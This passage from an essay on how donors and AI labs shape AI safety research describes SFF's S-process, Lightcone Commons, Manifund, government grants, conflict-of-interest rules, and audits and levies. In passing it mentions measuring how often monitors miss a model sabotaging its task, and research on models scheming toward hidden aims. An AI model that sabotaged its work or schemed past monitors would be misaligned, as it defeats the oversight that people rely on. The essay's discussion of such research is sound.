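A study would need about 78 affected groups and 78 others to detect an effect of 9 points. That total of 156 is slightly more than the roughly 150 safety organisations Kidd counted in 2025. The study would need only 16 groups on each side to detect an effect of 20 points. A study that found no difference could therefore rule out a very large effect but not a moderate one.

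Following individual researchers would provide more data, though colleagues in the same group tend to change together, so they add less information than the same number of unconnected researchers. Bosten and Kleinberg proposed something similar for language researchers, comparing each person's work before and after they join a company. In AI safety, such a comparison could show whether people stop writing about certain subjects when they move from a nonprofit to a lab.

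### Testing the effect on results

To test whether funders affect what researchers conclude, several teams with different funders would need to answer the same question about the same model, as rival drug companies have done with the same pills. Even a convincing study of research topics would not show this. The teams could estimate, for example, how often a monitor misses a model sabotaging its task. Each team would register its method in advance and publish whatever it found. One such comparison would be weak evidence, because teams also differ in skill, but a consistent gap between differently funded teams over 20 or 30 models would be hard to dismiss.

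A cheaper test would use existing reports. Independent experts could read the evidence with the conclusions and names removed, write their own conclusions, and compare them with the published ones. The comparison could reveal the kind of mismatch between results and conclusions that Cochrane found in drug trials. The test would work best where evaluators can publish most of their evidence.

Such a test should look for bias in both directions. A paper that Transformer discusses compares research on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, with the ape language research of 50 years ago. It warns that people who already fear rogue AI may read too much into ambiguous behaviour. Donors who worry about catastrophe could encourage the same mistake. If nonprofits that depend on their grants consistently found more danger than government teams did, that would be evidence of a funding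 effect, but it would work against the labs' interest in reassuring the public.

Donations from Anthropic's staff will offer a better opportunity to test whether funding affects findings than either of the earlier changes. Researchers know roughly when the money will arrive, so they can record now what groups study and conclude, publish their predictions, and see which groups change after accepting the money.

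## What would make the research less dependent?

Funders, training programmes and legislators can try to make the field less dependent on a few donors and labs without waiting for such studies. They can add people who decide where the money goes, bring in new money, limit the influence of funders and labs by rule or by law, or back founders who rely less on outside signals. These remedies often reduce one kind of dependence but not the others.

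### Several judges for one donor's money

A donor who can't read every proposal usually hires staff, and grantees then have to satisfy those staff. Jaan Tallinn instead divides his money among a changing panel of outsiders, called recommenders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls its system the S-process, short for "simulation process". Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, described it after serving as a recommender:

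1. Groups apply, and people called speculation granters can give some of them quick money at once. An application that gets at least $10,000 this way goes to the recommenders, who can also pick up others.
2. Each recommender draws a curve for each group, showing how much good the next dollar would do at every level of funding.
3. The recommenders meet, argue and revise their curves.
4. Tallinn decides how much money each recommender will control.
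5. The recommenders take turns. Each one's next $1,000 goes to the group with the highest remaining value on that recommender's curves, after counting what everyone has already given.

Suppose three recommenders each control $200,000 and give it away in steps of $100,000. The table uses invented numbers to show how much each recommender values a project's first, second and third $100,000.

| Recommender | Monitoring | Evaluations | Theory |
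|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9, 7, 5 | 8, 6, 4 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Ben | 8, 6, 4 | 9, 7, 5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Cleo | 5, 4, 3 | 5, 4, 3 | 10, 8, 1 |

Ana funds monitoring, Ben funds evaluations and Cleo funds theory on both turns, so each project receives $200,000. If they had averaged their values instead, even the third $100,000 for monitoring would have scored higher (4) than the first $100,000 for theory (3.3). Monitoring and evaluations would have received $300,000 each, and theory would have received nothing.

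The S-process protects a project that one judge loves, even if the others dismiss it. Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) wrote that it generally favours projects that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund". This addresses the selection problem fairly directly, because a group can get funding without matching the field's average taste.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round had a main panel and two smaller ones, one giving extra weight to fairness and the other to freedom. According to the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the freedom panel recommended about $1 million for PIBBSS, a research group that draws on biology and social science, while the main panel recommended $12,000 and the fairness panel recommended nothing. These figures exaggerate the disagreement, because recommenders have less reason to fund a group once they see that someone else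 has. But they suggest that PIBBSS needed only one enthusiastic panel to get substantial funding.

The fund also runs a simulated recommender that averages everyone's curves. Its recommendations accounted for only about a tenth of the 2025 money, but for $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR.AI. FAR.AI looks like the kind of group that many judges like but few rank first.

Tallinn keeps a good deal of control, since he chooses the recommenders and sets their budgets. The fund expected the fairness and freedom panels to direct $2–4 million each, but the freedom panel directed $14 million and the fairness panel $1.8 million.

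### Lightcone Commons and Manifund

Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, opened a version of the S-process to anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year. His tentative list of funding for the first round included $10 million from Tallinn, on condition that others gave as much, and about $5 million from Moskovitz. Two anonymous donors had offered at least $5 million between them, and two smaller funds had offered about $4 million.

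Donors who want to support the same group split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one has $4 million to give, another has $1 million, and both want a group to get $100,000. They pay $80,000 and $20,000. If only the smaller donor wants the group to get another $50,000, that donor pays all of it. No donor can veto another's grant, so one who dislikes controversy can avoid a topic without stopping others from funding it.

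The platform creates some new dependence. Habryka personally selects the evaluators (Lightcone Commons's name for its recommenders), unless a donor brings their own. His staff rate every application before the evaluators see it. Evaluators earn 2% of the money they direct, so one who directs $3 million gets $60,000. The fee pays for careful work, but it also gives evaluators a reason to tell donors what they want to hear.

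Manifund gives individuals, called regrantors, budgets to spend as they choose. In *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)*, someone who had maintained a list of funders for several years complained that many of the best regrantors made few grants, and objected strongly to some of the others, including a founder of Mechanize, which sells training environments. Manifund replied that critics should judge regrantors by their grants, and that it was "pretty pluralistic", having helped PauseAI receive money from SFF. Any varied panel of regrantors will probably include people whom some in the field consider dangerous.

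### When the judges know each other

Adding recommenders helps much less if they think alike. Suppose each of six recommenders has a 10% chance of wanting to back an unusual project. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. If they fall into two groups of three friends who always agree, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9², or 19%.

The same people turn up repeatedly in funding decisions. Mowshowitz has been a Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommender three times, is an evaluator for Lightcone Commons and has been a Manifund regrantor. Three of the six people named in *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) served again in 2025. The seven evaluators Habryka had confirmed for his first round included himself, two leaders of MIRI and the person who ran both of the smaller contributing funds. In SFF's 2021 round, one recommender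 found that most of the money went to groups with explicit effective altruism branding, although the fund has no formal link to that movement.

Friendship also affects which applicants get a hearing. Mowshowitz wrote that he felt most confident when someone he trusted worked on a project or vouched for it. He asked whether this created an insider-outsider problem and answered, "Oh, hell yes." He had tried to correct for it but doubted he had done enough.

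However, these judges belong to a different circle from Coefficient's staff. Yudkowsky is an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, and Habryka had named him among the people whose work Open Philanthropy would no longer support. Mowshowitz gave more weight to groups that would struggle to raise money elsewhere, and less to METR, which he expected others to fund. A panel of friends can therefore widen the range of work funded across the field, even if its members agree too much, but it does little for groups that both circles overlook.

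The early stage of the S-process may be a bigger obstacle to unusual projects. SFF refills speculation granters' budgets according to how highly the recommenders later rate their choices. Someone who works on the system acknowledged in the comments on the *Opinionated Review* that this rewards granters for predicting the recommenders' preferences. An unusual proposal can fail at this stage, and the one recommender who would have loved it will then see it only if they go looking for it.

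### What the S-process costs

A recommender in the 2026 round described the process's problems in *SFF is very suboptimal*. Applicants wait five months after the deadline for a decision. The fund asked recommenders to rate their interest in 150 to 200 applications in one hour, or 18 to 24 seconds each. The recommender read none of the applications in full, and thought several colleagues had drawn curves that didn't match their opinions. One colleague's curves initially implied that no applicant could make good use of more than about $1.7 million.

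The fund replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 of the roughly 200 proposals, and that speculation granters had approved more than $8 million within two months for groups that couldn't wait. Even the critic guessed that the grants achieved more than half of what a better system would have with the same budget, and credited the process with avoiding a large transfer of power from donors to staff. Habryka hopes to make decisions in two to three weeks once his platform moves to monthly rounds.

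### Money from governments and universities

Public programmes can reach researchers outside both circles. The UK's Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Its staff shortlisted 101, expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and the programme funded 60. The recipients include the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study how rules and information change people's behaviour, and two Stanford researchers who want to make the results of AI training more predictable.

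Professors with permanent posts keep their salaries even if they lose a grant. This gives them a kind of independence that a nonprofit's staff can't have, whichever philanthropist funds it.

Some of the Alignment Project's money comes from the labs. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the £27 million, or about 21%, and Anthropic and Microsoft also contributed. UK AISI ran the selection, so these contributions don't obviously give the companies influence over particular grants. But the people running the programme have some reason to consider what its backers would find useful if they want them to contribute again. The *Opinionated Review* complained that the programme's research priorities mostly avoided the hardest part of alignment, and that some came close to work that makes AI more capable. The reviewer had seen few of the grants and thought the programme might still turn out to be one of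 the best funders.

Schmidt Sciences also funds mainly academics. Its grantees don't depend on Coefficient, but they still have some tie to a lab because the money comes from Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, which owns DeepMind.

Other new money may not reach this kind of research. The Humanity AI coalition plans to spend $500 million, but Granted AI (2026), a company that writes about grants, found no technical safety groups among the nine organisations that received the coalition's first $18 million. The coalition cares more about AI's effects on democratic society. Its grants could make the field's funding look more varied without making Redwood and similar groups any less dependent.

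Some researchers would rather have no funding than government funding. In one forum debate, an alignment researcher argued that politicians can't tell which projects are useful, so they defer to whoever looks like an expert. The researcher predicted that if a government spent $100 billion a year, nearly useless projects would soon make up more than 90% of the field, and the people running them would decide what counts as success and who gets the next grants. Cancer research can survive a lot of waste because clinical trials eventually show which treatments work, but alignment has no equivalent test.

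Others replied that private grantmakers also rely on superficial signs of quality. One pointed to France, where many permanent, publicly funded posts have helped make the country a leader in pure mathematics. That comparison is limited because mathematicians can check each other's proofs. The objection also applies less to a £27 million programme than to a sudden, large influx of money, and a similar influx of private donations from Anthropic's founders could do the same damage.

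Slow review is a more ordinary drawback. A commenter on *SFF is very suboptimal* who was used to the US National Institutes of Health said its applications can exceed 100 pages, mostly boilerplate. The Alignment Project launched in July 2025 and planned to open its second round the following summer, so someone who missed the first call could have waited about a year to apply. Research on a particular model may be out of date by then.

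### Rules on conflicts of interest

New donors and judges will have their own ties, so the field also needs rules for handling those ties. Disclosure is the easiest rule to adopt, but it works badly if nobody checks. Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted more than a thousand recipients of Meta's grants or fellowships on the company's research blog, but found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's money. Some recipients may have published nothing relevant, so the difference between the two counts doesn't show how many broke the rules. But several authors had acknowledged industry funding and still declared no competing interests.

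Bak-Coleman and colleagues want journals to ask authors, reviewers and editors about ties more than once, share a database of the answers, and retract papers whose authors hid a conflict of interest. They also want researchers to declare past funding and special access to data. Declaring access matters for AI safety evaluators because they depend on the labs for it.

Recusal goes further by removing a person from a decision. SFF's recommenders declare their ties at the start of a round, and the other recommenders vote on which decisions each person should stay out of. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, sat on the main panel in 2025. That panel recommended only $46,000 for MIRI, while the freedom panel recommended $1.56 million. Recusal may explain part of the difference. If so, it did MIRI little harm, because a group in this system needs only one strong supporter without a conflict. A committee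 that votes could reject a good proposal under the same rule, because the people who understand it best would be excluded.

MATS requires people to declare ties to anyone in their reporting chain, colleagues at the same organisation, romantic or sexual partners, and frequent research collaborators, and tries to limit the effect of those ties. It also chooses some mentors as "diversity picks" and puts people with divergent views on the committee that selects mentors. The diversity picks probably do more than the declarations to change what trainees work on, because committee members with no personal ties can still favour the same kinds of research.

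How much MATS's diversity picks help depends on which differences it looks for. If a mentor has an unusual technical idea but still measures success by whether a lab hires the trainee, the labs have as much influence as before. MATS could make this easier to judge by publishing how many mentors work at labs and how many of its diversity picks disagree with the labs about what is worth studying.

A group can rely less on one source by limiting the donations it accepts, as METR does by refusing money from lab employees. SFF takes a milder approach, pledging some grants that it pays only if the group raises money elsewhere. In 2025 these matching pledges made up about $9.7 million of SFF's $34.3 million in funding, including $719,000 of FAR.AI's grant.

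Matching has problems too. Some of the other donors would have given anyway, and the 2026 recommender thought few of the judges understood how the pledges worked. Moskovitz's money now reaches groups through both Coefficient and Lightcone Commons, so one of his grants could in principle unlock another, which a commenter on *Lightcone Commons* pointed out would be strange. A limit on how much a group takes from one source should therefore count donors rather than the organisations that pass on their money.

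### Audits and levies

Voluntary rules do little to restrain a lab that can refuse access or control what outsiders see. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how Meta secretly introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content while working with academics to study its effect on the 2020 American election. They compare this to a factory that installs air filters only while someone is measuring its pollution. An AI lab could similarly monitor its models more carefully while an evaluator is visiting.

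Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, called this the first such requirement in any state. The requirement should make it harder for a lab to escape scrutiny by declining its next assessment. But it may not make the auditor independent, because that depends on who chooses and pays the auditor.

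A company usually chooses and pays its own financial auditor, who then has a reason to be lenient to keep the client. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat likewise chose and paid the firms that checked their pollution, and those firms often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In an experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan randomly assigned auditors to a randomly selected group of factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

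A legislature could copy this system for AI. Labs would pay a fixed fee to a regulator, which would assign an auditor to each audit at random and have a second team repeat part of the work. The labs would still pay for the audits but couldn't reward a lenient auditor. If Illinois allows each lab to choose its own auditor, the market for audits could resemble the one in Gujarat before the experiment.

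AI is harder to audit than factory emissions. A second team can check from the logs whether a lab switched off a monitor, but it can't yet measure a model's alignment as reliably. Also, few organisations have the skills to audit AI. If only three could do the work, random assignment would still give a lab its preferred auditor a third of the time.

A levy would require labs by law to pay into a research fund that others spend. The closest thing so far is the labs' voluntary $10 million AI Safety Fund. An outside body, the Meridian Institute, managed it at first, but announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, according to Frontier Model Forum. *The case for independent AI safety funding*, an appeal for a fund that competes for donors, said the AI Safety Fund concentrated on testing models for dangerous abilities and potential misuse. The appeal also argued that labs tend to neglect alignment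 theory and the study of small models. An outside manager may therefore do little to broaden the research if the companies paying for it can still influence the topics.

A 0.1% levy on the revenue of a lab that takes in $50 billion a year would raise $50 million annually, about five times the AI Safety Fund's total. But if a research pool's income depended on the labs' revenue, the people running it would have a reason to want the labs to grow. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority avoids this problem by setting its budget first and then dividing the cost among the firms it regulates. A pool for AI safety research could do the same, with a board that included nobody from a lab.

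Compulsory schemes also bring back the kind of capture Stigler described. Labs would lobby over the rules, and the largest might welcome expensive audits smaller competitors could barely afford. A regulator's staff may hope for jobs at the companies they supervise.

### Founders who can judge research

The LessWrong commenter who set out the argument about captured founders had more hope for founders with their own research judgement. Such founders have some idea whether a project is working before any funder or lab reacts to it.

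Kidd's answer, by contrast, was a larger and more varied field. We can compare the two remedies using the earlier example of funders who weight a project's usefulness to labs twice as heavily as its safety value and support the tenth of proposals that look best. The numbers are illustrative, and the average proposal starts at 0 on both measures.

| Change | Safety value of funded projects | Usefulness to labs |
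|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 1.17 |
| Twice as many similar proposals, same number funded | 0.69 | 1.38 |
| Twice as many similar proposals, twice as many funded | 0.59 | 1.17 |
| Founders' judgement raises every proposal's safety value by 0.5 | 1.09 | 1.17 |

Adding more proposals of the same kind leaves the tilt towards the labs at two to one. Kidd's remedy relies on the new organisations being different, but different proposals help only if someone will fund them, so the remedy works best alongside funders who disagree with each other. Better founders help even if the funders stay the same, though the size of the gain in the table is an assumption.

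Research-minded founders may also need less money. In 2025 SFF recommended $258,000 for research led by John Wentworth, $230,000 for David Lorell's and $202,000 for James Payor's. Together these amounts come to less than a fiftieth of Coefficient's $36.6 million grant to Redwood. A team that size can seek support from several funders, so the claim that only one funder could pay for it doesn't apply. But small teams can't run the most expensive experiments or train hundreds of newcomers, and relying on them would mean giving up most of the growth Kidd wants.

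These founders still need someone to recognise their judgement, and that someone is usually another member of the same community.

| Remedy | What it weakens | What it leaves in place | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-process and Lightcone Commons | One funder's taste deciding which groups survive | Judges' shared circle, and donors' control of budgets | Hurried reading and slow rounds |
| Independent regrantors | The need for a committee's approval | The platform's choice of regrantors | Uneven activity and quality |
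| Government and university money | Reliance on a few philanthropists | Labs' contributions to public programmes | Long applications and slow review |
| Disclosure and recusal | Personal ties in particular decisions | Shared beliefs and prestige | Loss of informed judges |
| Donation limits and matching pledges | Reliance on one donor | The same donor giving through several funds | Good groups left short of money |
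| "Diversity picks" among mentors | Crowding into popular topics | Labs' pay and prestige | Disputes over which differences count |
| Audits with assigned auditors | Labs' power to refuse scrutiny or reward leniency | Weak methods and few qualified auditors | Legislation, and a burden on smaller labs |
| Levies spent by an outside board | Labs' control over the research they pay for | Lobbying over the board and its rules | Legislation and administration |
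| Founders with research judgement | The need to let funders and labs define good work | Dependence on grants and peers' approval | Slower growth |
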